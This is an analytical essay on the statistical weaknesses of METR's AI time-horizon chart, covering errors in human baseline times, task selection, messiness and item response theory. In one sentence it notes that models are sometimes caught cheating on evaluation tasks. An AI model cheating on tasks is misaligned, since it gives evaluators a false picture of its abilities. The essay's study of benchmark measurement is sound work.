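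METR's task times contain errors in both directions. Leaving out failed human attempts makes the longest tasks look too short. This pushes a below 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that it may lead them to underestimate the pace of improvement. In 50 screen recordings that METR reviewed, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If such overheads inflate the times for short tasks, the range of task lengths looks narrower than it is, which also makes growth look slower.

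Random errors can have the opposite effect at the top of the suite. Suppose METR records a task at 25 hours. Because tasks that long are rare, it is more likely to be a shorter task whose baseliner was slow than a longer one whose baseliner was fast. The longest recorded times therefore tend to be overestimates, even if recorded times across the suite are too low as often as they are too high.

### Noise, curve shapes and capped times

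Barry, writing for METR in March 2026, tried to measure how much such errors matter. Repeated attempts at the same task suggested that 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. For expert estimates the factor is about four, based on tasks for which METR had both an estimate and, later, a successful attempt. That figure may be too low for tasks that nobody has finished.

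Barry then recalculated the horizons under different assumptions. The results changed most for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model whose 12-hour horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Other curve shapes | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Correction for noise in human times | About 30% lower at the frontier, with 0% to 60% possible | About 20% higher, with 0% to 50% possible |
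| Human times capped at eight hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | Smaller change |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for others | Lower for many recent models |

Curve shape matters because a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a strong model fails a few of them, the only way to fit those failures is to flatten the whole curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. Barry showed this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

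A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted results on unseen task families better than the other curves Barry tried. Estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

The noise in the human times can't be removed directly, so Barry estimated its effect by adding more, using a method called SIMEX. He multiplied the recorded times by further random errors, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to the case of no error. This lowered the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The result is very uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data probably already contain raised the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%, depending on the random draw. Capping the recorded times at eight hours is a cruder test of whether the long horizons come from a few tasks whose times were greatly overestimated.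 The cap made only a modest difference, and some models' horizons remained above eight hours.

All these corrections fall well inside the model's 95% confidence interval, which Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. Which models they affect matters more for the trend. Barry found that noise in human times had no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, so correcting for it lowers the end of the trend line rather than the whole line. The drop from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes is about 0.65 of a doubling. That is less than 5% of the roughly 14 doublings since GPT-2, but over 20% of the three doublings in a year at the recent pace.

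### Failed attempts and the reanalysis of November 2026

METR's method treats a task's human time as exact, even if it rests on one or two attempts or on a guess. On November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that accounts for the uncertainty in those times when estimating the horizons and the doubling time. Doing so widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14% and changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation.

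The horizons themselves moved much more. If the human times for all tasks are off by the same factor, one as large as the typical spread between people, horizons shift up or down by a factor of 2.3, the constant c in the derivation above. That is 1.2 doublings, so the date of any milestone moves by about eight months at the long-run rate, while the growth rate stays the same.

The reanalysis also used the failed human attempts that METR discards. If someone gives up after three hours, the task would probably have taken them longer than that. Medical researchers use a similar method, called survival analysis, for patients who leave a trial early, and Rein and Kwa had both mentioned it as a possible refinement. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28–47%. Even if the oldest model had gained 28% and the newest 47%, the gap between them would have grown by only 0.2 of a doubling.

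How much a failed attempt should count depends on why the person failed, and METR and some of its critics disagree about the reason. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* treats the failures as genuine and redefines the horizon as the longest task length at which a model still succeeds more often than the human baseliners. By that definition, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

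The gap arises because people also succeed less often on longer tasks. Suppose that each time task length doubles, the baseliners' log-odds of success fall 70% as much as the model's. When the model improves equally at every length, the point where the two curves cross then moves 1/(1 − 0.7), or 3.3, times as many doublings as the model's 50% horizon does. Such a measure depends heavily on how often people fail, and METR has good reason to distrust its data on human failures. Its method gives the baseliners themselves a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, although they could be paid for up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to the pay scheme. The reanalysis doesn't settle this dispute, since it kept METR's definition of the horizon and changed only the human times.

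ErnestScribbler identified a bias that could change the doubling time but couldn't be tested with the available data. Stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than the people who timed the easy tasks would have needed. Since harder tasks tend to be longer, *a* would be below 1 and true growth would be faster than measured. If the error grows from zero for one-hour tasks to half the true length for 30-hour tasks, a measured doubling time of four months corresponds to a true one of 3.2 months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

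*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four statistical models to METR's data. All four matched past growth about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

### Errors in the tasks themselves

The derivation with c and a covers errors in the times assigned to tasks, but not a suite whose content changes with task length. In the invented example with domains A and B, the horizon grew elevenfold even though neither model did worse on longer tasks within a domain. Every human time in that example was exactly right, so correcting the times would not have revealed the problem.

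Kwa and colleagues looked for effects of this kind by subtracting the success that human time predicts from each model's actual success on each task. The remainders had an average correlation of 0.38 between models, so some tasks are easier or harder for models in general than their length suggests. Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of the analytical choices, often a factor of two in either direction. For example, removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven (last row of the table above), almost entirely because the model did very well on the five RE-Bench problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those five problems.

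For METR's 2025 study, Megan Kinniment led a test of whether one such property, messiness, distorts the trend. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the cleaner tasks. This is evidence that messiness doesn't distort the trend, but none of the tasks scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, and writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

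METR's confidence intervals can't show whether other task properties, such as subject, affect the trend, because every resample draws on the same suite. If most of the ten-hour tasks are about one subject and most of the ten-minute tasks are about another, nearly every resample will have the same imbalance, and the interval around the doubling time will not reflect it.

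## The case that the choice of tasks shapes the curve

METR's critics argue that its task suite has this kind of imbalance. How much each objection matters depends on whether it would change only the level of the trend line, the slope of the success curves (and so the number of doublings each improvement adds), or the growth of the horizon between model generations.

### Security contests and machine learning

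In 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly one to four hours. *How to game the METR plot*, published that December, points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were that long. According to HCAST's documentation, most of its tasks between 1.5 and 3.5 hours involve machine learning engineering or are security contests, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. METR used only part of HCAST, so the exact mix among the 14 may differ.

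The essay's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025 with a measured horizon of 59 minutes. It solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, which by itself would suggest a horizon of more than an hour. But it solved none of the six tasks between two and four hours, and those failures lowered the whole fitted curve. According to the essay, the model probably failed these tasks because of their subject rather than their length. Most of the six were probably security contests, and AI companies were wary at the time of training models to hack.

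Six failures are weaker evidence than they look, because a model with a horizon of 59 minutes and a slope like GPT-5's should solve only about 30% of tasks that take just under three hours. If it either always or never solves a given task, it has about a one in eight chance of failing all six tasks by luck.

Later results are harder to reconcile with length as the main cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of two to four hours, and xAI's Grok 4 showed a similar pattern. The longer group includes the machine learning problems from RE-Bench, while the shorter one has many security contests, so subject is an obvious explanation. Chance is another, since both groups are small. The usual pattern returned above 16 hours, where Opus 4.5 solved no tasks, though its fitted curve implied a success rate of about 25%.

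If subject matters this much, a developer's training priorities can change the horizon. Suppose a model solves 80% of 15-minute tasks and 30% of four-hour tasks, which gives it a 50% horizon of 84 minutes. Half of the four-hour tasks are security contests, of which it solves 10%, and it solves 50% of the rest. Its developer then trains it on practice contests until it also solves half of the security contests in the suite. It now solves 50% of four-hour tasks, so its horizon is four hours. The horizon has grown by one and a half doublings, or ten months of progress at the long-run rate, although the model has improved only at security. The same effort spent on a subject outside the suite would not have changed the horizon.

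The essay doesn't accuse anyone of doing this to look good on METR's chart. Developers have commercial reasons to work on the same skills, and OpenAI has said that it targets them in its Codex coding models. A co-author of the METR study disagreed with parts of the essay, but replied that the limited number and distribution of tasks were among the main reasons people over-interpret time horizons.

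A steady focus on these subjects would make the time horizon longer there than in other kinds of work, but would not change how fast it grows. The focus would distort the doubling time only if it intensified over the years or moved in turn to the subjects of longer and longer tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some evidence that it has intensified. It found faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have explicitly targeted. It found no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine learning test in which models work without external tools, a set-up that recent training has neglected. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before the current style of training, so a real acceleration there could have gone unnoticed.

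### Which long tasks reach a benchmark

Evaluators can use a task only if they can write it down, time people doing it and score the result. This is rarely a problem for ten-minute tasks, but it is harder for week-long ones. The instructions have to contain everything an employee would have picked up from colleagues and past projects. Someone has to be willing to work on the task for a week while METR times them. Because METR scores the result with a program, the task's writer also has to specify in advance what a correct answer looks like, which leaves whoever does the task less room to decide what is worth doing.

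METR spent several researcher-years collecting human times for HCAST and RE-Bench, and the set is still incomplete. Most work that takes people more than 16 hours isn't fully self-contained, so the long tasks that reach a benchmark are an unusual sample of long work. Every task in METR's 2025 suite is self-contained, but Kwa notes for METR that most projects that take people months involve working with others. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* adds that METR selected HCAST tasks that need only text.

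Copying existing software is one of the few kinds of very long work that pass all these tests. The original program shows what the copy should do, and evaluators can check the copy by comparing the two programs' outputs. METR and Epoch AI built the MirrorCode benchmark on this principle. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit from the benchmark, a task Epoch AI believes would take an engineer weeks. But models had solved part of MirrorCode while its makers were still developing it, and METR found it less representative than METR's existing tasks.

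Cotra describes the same pattern outside benchmarks. Agents have written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a very large game, all of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. All of these projects had very precise specifications.

Precisely specified tasks with automatic scoring also resemble the problems that developers train on. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Kwa observes that any task a program can grade can be used for this training. To write gradable tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities, METR would therefore have to make them more realistic than the developers' training problems, and Kwa says this is hard. Understanding AI raises the same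 worry about benchmarks in general, because their tasks tend to be well defined, self-contained and easy to check.

Automatic scoring can also count work as finished when a person wouldn't. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real changes to two large open-source projects, and METR ran the tests that the human developers had written for each change. The agent's code often worked but wasn't ready to use, because it had too few tests of its own, broke the project's formatting rules or was poorly written. Eighteen tasks are too few to say how large the gap is between passing the tests and being ready to use. If the gap stays the same size as models improve, it changes the level of the horizon but not its growth rate.

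Selection among long tasks has a worse effect. Short tasks are easy to specify whatever their subject, so a benchmark can include a fair range of them. The long tasks it includes are the well-specified ones, on which models do better. This makes the success curve shallower than it would be if the long tasks were representative. For example, the log-odds of success might fall by 0.8 per doubling of task length on a representative set of work and by 0.565 on the benchmark. If a new model then gains the same amount in log-odds at every length, its horizon grows by 1.4 times as many doublings on the benchmark as on the representative set. This error occurs even if the selection rule stays the same over time.

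### Writing tasks for next year's models

Kwa describes a rule of writing tasks that models may manage in a year or two. The rule is practical because a task can't distinguish between models if they all pass it or will all fail it for a decade. Kwa acknowledges that selection bias is still possible, even though METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and models.

The rule selects short tasks that are hard for their length, because models can't do them yet, and long tasks that are easy for their length, because models might do them next year. In the invented example below, evaluators start with 200 ideas for ten-minute tasks and 200 for ten-hour tasks. They drop 120 of the short ones that the current model already solves and 100 of the long ones that look hopeless. A year later, a new model solves 10 more of the short tasks and 20 more of the long ones, all of them among the tasks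 the evaluators kept.

| | All ideas | Tasks in the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, 10-minute tasks | 180 of 200 (90%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Current model, 10-hour tasks | 20 of 200 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Current model, 50% horizon | 77 minutes | 61 minutes |
| New model, 10-minute tasks | 190 of 200 (95%) | 70 of 80 (88%) |
| New model, 10-hour tasks | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
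| New model, 50% horizon | 162 minutes | 296 minutes |

The horizon roughly doubles in the year when measured on all the ideas, but grows almost fivefold (2.3 doublings) on the suite. Looking only at the current model would not have revealed this difference in growth, because its horizon was slightly shorter on the suite than on all the ideas.

The example assumes that the evaluators predicted perfectly which long tasks models would learn to do. Worse predictions would shrink the error, as would keeping some tasks that look hopeless. The rule can't explain the early part of the trend, because METR didn't run models on the SWAA questions while writing them. It applies mainly to the longer tasks, and therefore to recent growth. A suite that nobody updates should lose this bias as models learn to do the tasks that were within reach, but each new batch of tasks can bring it back.

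### METR's messiness scores

METR tested for part of this problem in 2025. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that distinguish hard real-world work from typical benchmark tasks, such as limited resources, surroundings that change during the work, and mistakes with serious consequences. They scored every task of a minute or longer by how many of these features it had, then compared its actual success rate with the rate its length predicted.

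Models did worse on the messier tasks. Each additional point of messiness went with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than task length predicted, and messiness explained about 25% of the variation that length did not. This is slightly more than the effect of doubling the time a task takes a human, which lowers average success by 7.6 points on tasks of more than a minute.

Messier tasks also tended to be longer, so messiness may confound the effect of task length within the suite. Suppose the average messiness score rises by three points between one-minute and 16-hour tasks. Messiness would then account for about 24 of the roughly 75 percentage points by which success falls over that range, and success on equally messy tasks would fall by only about five percentage points per doubling of task length. This bias would make growth look slower. If models' success rates rose equally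 at every task length, their horizons would grow about one and a half times as fast on equally messy tasks as on the actual suite.

METR's ten-hour tasks are messier than its ten-minute tasks, which should make the suite's curve steeper than it would be if messiness stayed constant across task lengths. But the suite leaves out badly specified long work, so its ten-hour tasks are probably much cleaner than most ten-hour office work. The curve is therefore more likely to be too shallow as a guide to how models would handle the long work that people actually do.

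Success rates rose by similar amounts over time on METR's messier and cleaner tasks. *The length of horizons* makes the fair objection that this is only weak evidence about real work, because the suite contains no very messy tasks. Nobody knows whether the eight-point penalty continues in a straight line beyond METR's range, but if it did, work that was six points messier than a given set of METR tasks would have a horizon about 80 times shorter.

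Companies' records of their own AI use suggest that the gap could be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inside OpenAI and Google with figures derived from METR's chart. At 80% success, the derived figures are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam blames the need to judge success mechanically, which favors clear-cut tasks over messy ones. But Naam derived the METR figures by converting scores on a general index of AI capability, and part of the gap may come from errors in that conversion or from employees giving models impossible tasks. Naam believes the gap is widening, in which case selection would affect the trend as well as the level.

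The responsible features are also hard to find one at a time. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* scored METR's tasks yes or no on the most popular explanations for why some tasks are harder for models, and found little relation between those scores and the models' results. Its author suggests that yes-or-no scores may have been too crude. Another possible reason is that a model caught cheating scores zero even on a task it could have solved honestly, which makes the results a less accurate measure of difficulty.

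### Tasks that call for judgment

METR has since tried tasks that no program can score. METR (2026) reported in September that it had given Claude Mythos 5.1 two such tasks before Anthropic deployed the model: a test of conceptual reasoning and an open-ended research assignment, called Sunlight, that ends in a written report. The November 20 update by Kinniment and colleagues included two tasks that depend on judgment and bear on whether AI could automate AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

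Newsroom America, summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's employees considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if METR set the bar below the standard its researchers would want for their own evaluations.

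These results support the critics on the level of the horizon, since a model can do very well on long programming tasks and still not produce an evaluation that an expert would use. They provide much less evidence about the trend. Performance on evaluation design clearly improved over the year, but verbal ratings don't give a doubling time to compare with growth on the main suite. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

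The slope is just as uncertain. To learn whether success falls faster with length on judgment tasks than on programming tasks, METR would need evaluation-design tasks of many lengths, with human times for each, but long judgment tasks are expensive to time and score.

### Witkin on realism and the baseliners

In *Against the METR graph*, the harshest published critique, Nathan Witkin argues that the flaws in METR's tasks and human times are so many, and interact so unpredictably, that the chart supports no meaningful conclusions.

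Witkin's argument about realism relies mostly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. Witkin notes that no model in the 2025 study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and thinks METR should have made this its headline result. But the messier half is also the longer half, and success rates on messier tasks of under an hour had risen by about 40 percentage points, so length must explain much of the low overall figure. Kwa replies that any benchmark has to trade realism against the diversity of its tasks and the cost of building and running them.

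Witkin also worries that models have seen some of the answers. About a third of the full HCAST collection has public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's suite and found that 11 consisted of tasks with public solutions and another 10 of tasks that were themselves public. Memorized answers would mostly raise the level of the curve if they helped every model equally, but they would distort the trend if newer models had seen more of them. When METR later removed the public tasks from its newer suite, only Claude Opus 4.6's horizon changed much.

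Witkin mainly criticizes the human times. METR recruited HCAST's 140 baseliners primarily through its employees' professional network, and the 2025 study had only about three successful attempts per task. Witkin argues that nobody can generalize from so few people, all from one circle, to engineers in general, let alone to "humans". Witkin expected the human times to have enormous confidence intervals, but when ErnestScribbler's reanalysis included that uncertainty, the horizons' intervals widened only modestly. However, the reanalysis covers random variation between the people METR timed, and can't reveal a bias that they all share.

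METR also paid its baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, and Witkin calls hourly pay the worst possible way to pay people whose speed one wants to measure. Anyone who succeeded received a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time spent on the task, and the fastest received the full rate multiplied by that average. Witkin argues that most people had little hope of being fastest and so earned more by working slowly.

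Whether working slowly pays depends on what else people could do with the time. At a rate of $80 an hour, on a task with an average time of four hours, someone who finishes in four hours without being fastest earns $480, and someone who takes six hours earns $640. The slower worker makes $107 an hour and the quicker one $120, so working slowly pays only if there is no other task to move on to. METR attributes many of the failed attempts to people giving up early to start something easier, which assumes that they had other tasks available.

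Even if the hourly pay slowed people down, it probably slowed them by a similar proportion at every task length, because both bonuses grow with task length. All the human times would then be too long by about the same factor, which would change the level of the horizon but not its growth rate.

Expertise matters more for the trend. METR's baseliners often worked outside their specialty, and the maintainers of METR's own code were 5 to 18 times faster than the baseliners. Witkin thinks specialists would save little time on very short tasks, which nobody can do much faster, but a lot on long ones. If so, the recorded times are inflated most for long tasks, which makes growth look faster than it is.

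METR did not comment on Witkin's article. In the January note, Kwa accepts that top engineers would be faster than METR's baseliners, but argues that consistency matters most and that the suite's wide range of task lengths protects the doubling-time estimate. The formula for errors in human time gives a rough test of this defense. Suppose that specialists would be five times faster on the suite's longest tasks and no faster on its shortest, with the advantage growing smoothly in between. Recorded times that span a 10,000-fold range would then span only a 2,000-fold range for specialists. Measured growth would be about 21% too fast, and a recorded doubling time of 207 days would correspond to 251 days in specialists' time. With an 18-fold advantage, it would correspond to 302 days. Kwa's defense therefore holds up fairly well for the long-run trend if the advantage is fivefold, but less well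 if it is much larger. The defense is weaker still for recent growth. If specialists had no advantage on one-hour tasks but a fivefold advantage on 30-hour tasks, they would need only six hours for a recorded 30-hour task, and a measured doubling time of four months over that range would correspond to about 7.6 months in specialists' time.

The bias that ErnestScribbler could not test, stronger baseliners on harder tasks, would push the other way and make growth look too slow.

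## The case that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty

Even if METR timed every task perfectly, human time would only be a stand-in for how hard each task is for a model, which determines whether the model succeeds. Some critics therefore argue that human time can be converted into difficulty, but that the conversion may change with task length or the kind of work. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty and ranks this, with the choice of tasks, among the biggest sources of uncertainty.

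A reader of *How to game the METR plot* illustrated the problem with a pocket calculator. The time a person needs to multiply two numbers by hand grows with the product of their digit counts, whereas a calculator gets every answer right until the result is too long for it. A ten-digit calculator can therefore multiply two five-digit numbers, which takes a person 25 single-digit multiplications, but it can't double an eleven-digit number, which takes only eleven.

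*The length of horizons* questions whether time measures difficulty even for people. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. One reply was that METR's trend is an empirical regularity and doesn't need a theory of difficulty. That is fair, but such a regularity is only useful for forecasting if the relationship between human time and difficulty is reasonably steady.

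On some kinds of work, human time is a less reliable measure of how hard a task is for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on everyday computer use, where they have to read a screen and operate programs. Of the tasks that are hard for people, 76% were also hard for agents, but so were 44% of the tasks that people find easy, because agents struggle with seeing and clicking. Agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer, but their success followed human time less closely than it does on METR's tasks.

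### Inferring difficulty from results

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, estimates difficulty without using human time at all. It works out the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty.

Here is an invented example with three AI models and four tasks.

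| Human time | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 75% | 90% | 96% | −1.1 |
| 3 minutes | 50% | 75% | 90% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 45% | 71% | 88% | 0.2 |
| 5 hours | 10% | 25% | 50% | 2.2 |
| **Ability** | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | |

On every task, Model Y's odds of success are three times Model X's, and Model Z's are three times Model Y's. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so each model's ability is 1.1 higher than the previous model's. Every model's odds are nine times lower on the five-hour task than on the three-minute one, so the five-hour task's difficulty is 2.2 higher. These calculations don't use the human times. Only the differences matter, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged.

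Comparing difficulty with human time then shows how much difficulty rises as tasks take longer. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes adds 0.2 to the difficulty, and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours adds 2.0, although both are tenfold increases in time. Model X has a 50% horizon of 3 minutes. A small gain in ability would raise its horizon to 30 minutes, but going from there to 5 hours would require a gain ten times as large.

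METR's success curve is a special case of this approach. METR assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time human time doubles, rather than estimating difficulty.

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tested how well that assumption holds. They used a version of item response theory with one more number per task, its discrimination, which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. They estimated the difficulty of METR's original 170 tasks from models' results and only then compared it with human time. A linear fit between difficulty and the logarithm of human time had an R² of 0.81, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

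The same exchange rate worked fairly well on Cybench, a set of security contests. Liu and colleagues used it to predict human times from models' results alone. For 92% of the tasks that at least one model had solved, the prediction was between half and twice the time the first human team took. They estimate that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months.

This is good evidence that human time tracks difficulty over METR's whole range. It is weaker evidence that the exchange rate is constant within that range, because a straight line can fit well overall and still miss a bend in the middle. The doubling time isn't a fully independent check on METR's doubling time, since METR's human times set the exchange rate.

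### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian looked for such a bend in October 2026, using 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models. Their starting point was the version of METR's method that Barry had found to predict best, in which every AI model has the same slope. They then replaced the straight line with a flexible one:

log-odds of success = a − b · f(log₂(t))

As before, t is human time, a differs between AI models and b is the slope. The new term, f, is a smooth curve that converts human time into difficulty. It can bend but never turn downwards, and it is the same for every AI model. Barry had tried a flexible curve, but fitted it to each AI model separately. Nguyen and Fithian think the separate fitting is why it predicted no better than METR's usual curve. With a shared curve, the results of all 26 models help to determine its shape.

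This shared curve is their Model 1. It still treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Their Model 2 drops that assumption, and makes a task's difficulty the sum of three parts:

difficulty = f(log₂(t)) + family effect + task effect

If every crossword task is harder for AI than its human time suggests, the family effect captures this. The task effect does the same for a single unusual task. The spread of both effects can differ by task length. Repeated runs of one AI model on the same task tend to have similar results, and Model 2 allows for this too. To predict success at a given task length, it averages over the difficulties that a new task of that length might have.

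The fitted curve of difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rises in a nearly straight line elsewhere. On average, a 30-minute task in METR's suite is only slightly harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Horizons within the flat stretch are also hard to estimate precisely. In the invented table, Model X succeeds 50% of the time on the 3-minute task and 45% of the time on the 30-minute task. If both rates were five points higher, its horizon would move from 3 minutes to 30.

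To check that the new curves weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian used cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each statistical model to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. They kept all the tasks in a family in the same group because they are so alike.

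They graded the predictions with four scores. Two measure the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. The other two grade the horizons directly, by penalizing failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. At the 80% horizon, the penalty for a failure on a shorter task is four times the penalty for a success on a longer one. They calculated each score with three ways of weighting the task families, and both new models scored better than the straight line in all 12 comparisons.

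Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. A straight line has to fall steadily through the flat stretch, so it predicts too much success at the short end of the stretch and too little at the long end. For some of these models, the new 50% horizons fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For most individual AI models, the improvement is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For the strongest models, all three methods give nearly the same curve, so the flat stretch has little effect on estimates of recent horizons.

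Nguyen and Fithian don't establish why the curve is flat in this range. METR's practice of writing tasks for next year's models may be the cause, since selecting tasks this way would produce this kind of flattening. A change in subject matter across the range could have the same effect. The curve comes from comparing different tasks, so it doesn't show that a two-minute task would stay equally hard if someone lengthened it to 30 minutes.

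### Ability labelled in minutes

Model 2 also gives each AI model an ability score, the a in the formula, which is not yet converted into human time. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores linearly to compare them with METR's horizons on a logarithmic axis. The two sets of numbers were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. If the horizons had a standard deviation of four doublings, the typical gap between the two sets would be a quarter of a doubling, or about 19%.

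METR's horizons match these ability scores better than they match Model 2's own horizons. The logarithm of the 50% horizon is a/b when f is a straight line, but when f is curved, the horizon is the human time at which f equals a/b. In the flat stretch, converting a/b to human time this way moves the horizon a long way. METR's method skips this conversion. Its estimate of a/b draws on an AI model's results on every task, from one-second questions to 30-hour projects. The straight line is nearly right over most of that range, so the estimate is about the same whether or not the curve has a flat stretch in the middle.

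METR's chart therefore measures ability on its suite better than it measures human time. When the chart rises from 3 minutes to 30, the AI models have improved about as much, in log-odds, as when it rises from 30 minutes to five hours. The labels in minutes are doubtful in the middle of the chart, where a model that METR places at 10 minutes might actually reach a 50% success rate at 3 minutes or at 25. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that if f is curved, METR's number shouldn't be called a time horizon in that range, though it may still be a valuable measure of ability.

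### Does the exponential come from the units?

If METR's chart mainly shows ability, its exponential growth might come from expressing that ability in minutes. In *How to game the METR plot*, the pseudonymous shash42 recovered METR's trend from overall accuracy alone and attributed the trend to the logistic curve.

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) found that METR's horizon is close to an exponential function of the share of tasks a model solves, with about one doubling for every six percentage points. A steady rise in that share therefore appears as exponential growth in the horizon.

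The six-point figure is about what one would expect from the suite's design. The tasks range in length from one second to 30 hours, a 108,000-fold difference, or 16.7 doublings. If METR had spread them evenly over those doublings, each doubling would contain 6.0% of the tasks, and a model that solved every task up to some length and none beyond it would gain six points each time that length doubled.

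Megan Kinniment of METR had given a similar explanation of the trend in a reply to shash42, and had shown that the trend remains when a cruder curve is fitted. Another reader pointed out that even a curve that drops suddenly from 100% success to zero would give nearly the same horizons, because every reasonable method puts the horizon near the middle of the range where success falls.

These replies answer the claim about the logistic curve. Whatever curve METR used, the horizon would have stalled if scores had stalled for a year. The horizon also isn't just another way of stating the score. If a model solves every task up to one hour and none beyond, in a suite with 50 tasks on each side, it scores 50%. Adding 100 tasks that take under an hour raises its score to 75%, but its horizon is still one hour. Lewis's formula works because METR spread its tasks fairly evenly, and Lewis accepts that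 the link between score and horizon is an empirical finding rather than a definition.

Lewis mainly objects to the unit, human time. A claim about how fast ability is growing needs an interval scale, on which every one-unit step is the same size. Temperature in degrees Celsius has this property, but exam marks don't. Someone who scores six out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores four, but not 50% better.

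Minutes of human time don't look like an interval scale for ability. Lewis cites 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If each minute represented the same gain in ability, this 426-minute increase would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Any exponential trend produces such results. A logarithmic scale gives a much more plausible comparison, with 1.3 doublings for this update and 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

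Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A mathematics student might need minutes for a problem that would take Lewis weeks with the textbooks, yet few people would call the student thousands of times more able. Psychologists often model the time people take on test questions this way, with each equal step in difficulty multiplying the time by the same factor. If Lewis is right, the exponential trend on METR's chart partly reflects how human time increases with difficulty, and AI ability could be rising at a steady rate.

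A co-author on METR's 2025 study, answering an early version of this argument, agreed that human time grows exponentially with an intuitive rating of complexity, because each step up in complexity multiplies the number of simpler tasks. Getting groceries, for example, consists of driving to the store, shopping and driving back. But the co-author did not expect a model with twice the horizon to feel twice as good. On work much longer than either model's horizon, a person might be only about 1.2 times as fast with the longer-horizon model, because they would step in half as often but need longer each time.

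The two sides disagree more about the chart's purpose than about the mathematics. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* counts time horizons among the "natural" metrics, which estimate a real-world quantity directly. Human time is the right unit for someone who wants to know when AI will complete month-long software tasks, and exponential growth in time horizons matters to them whether or not ability is also growing exponentially.

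### Order, step size and growth

The order of the models is the safest thing to read from the chart. Stretching the axis, even unevenly, doesn't change which model is higher, and Lewis accepts that a higher score usually indicates a better model. Noise and the choice of tasks can still affect the differences between neighbouring models.

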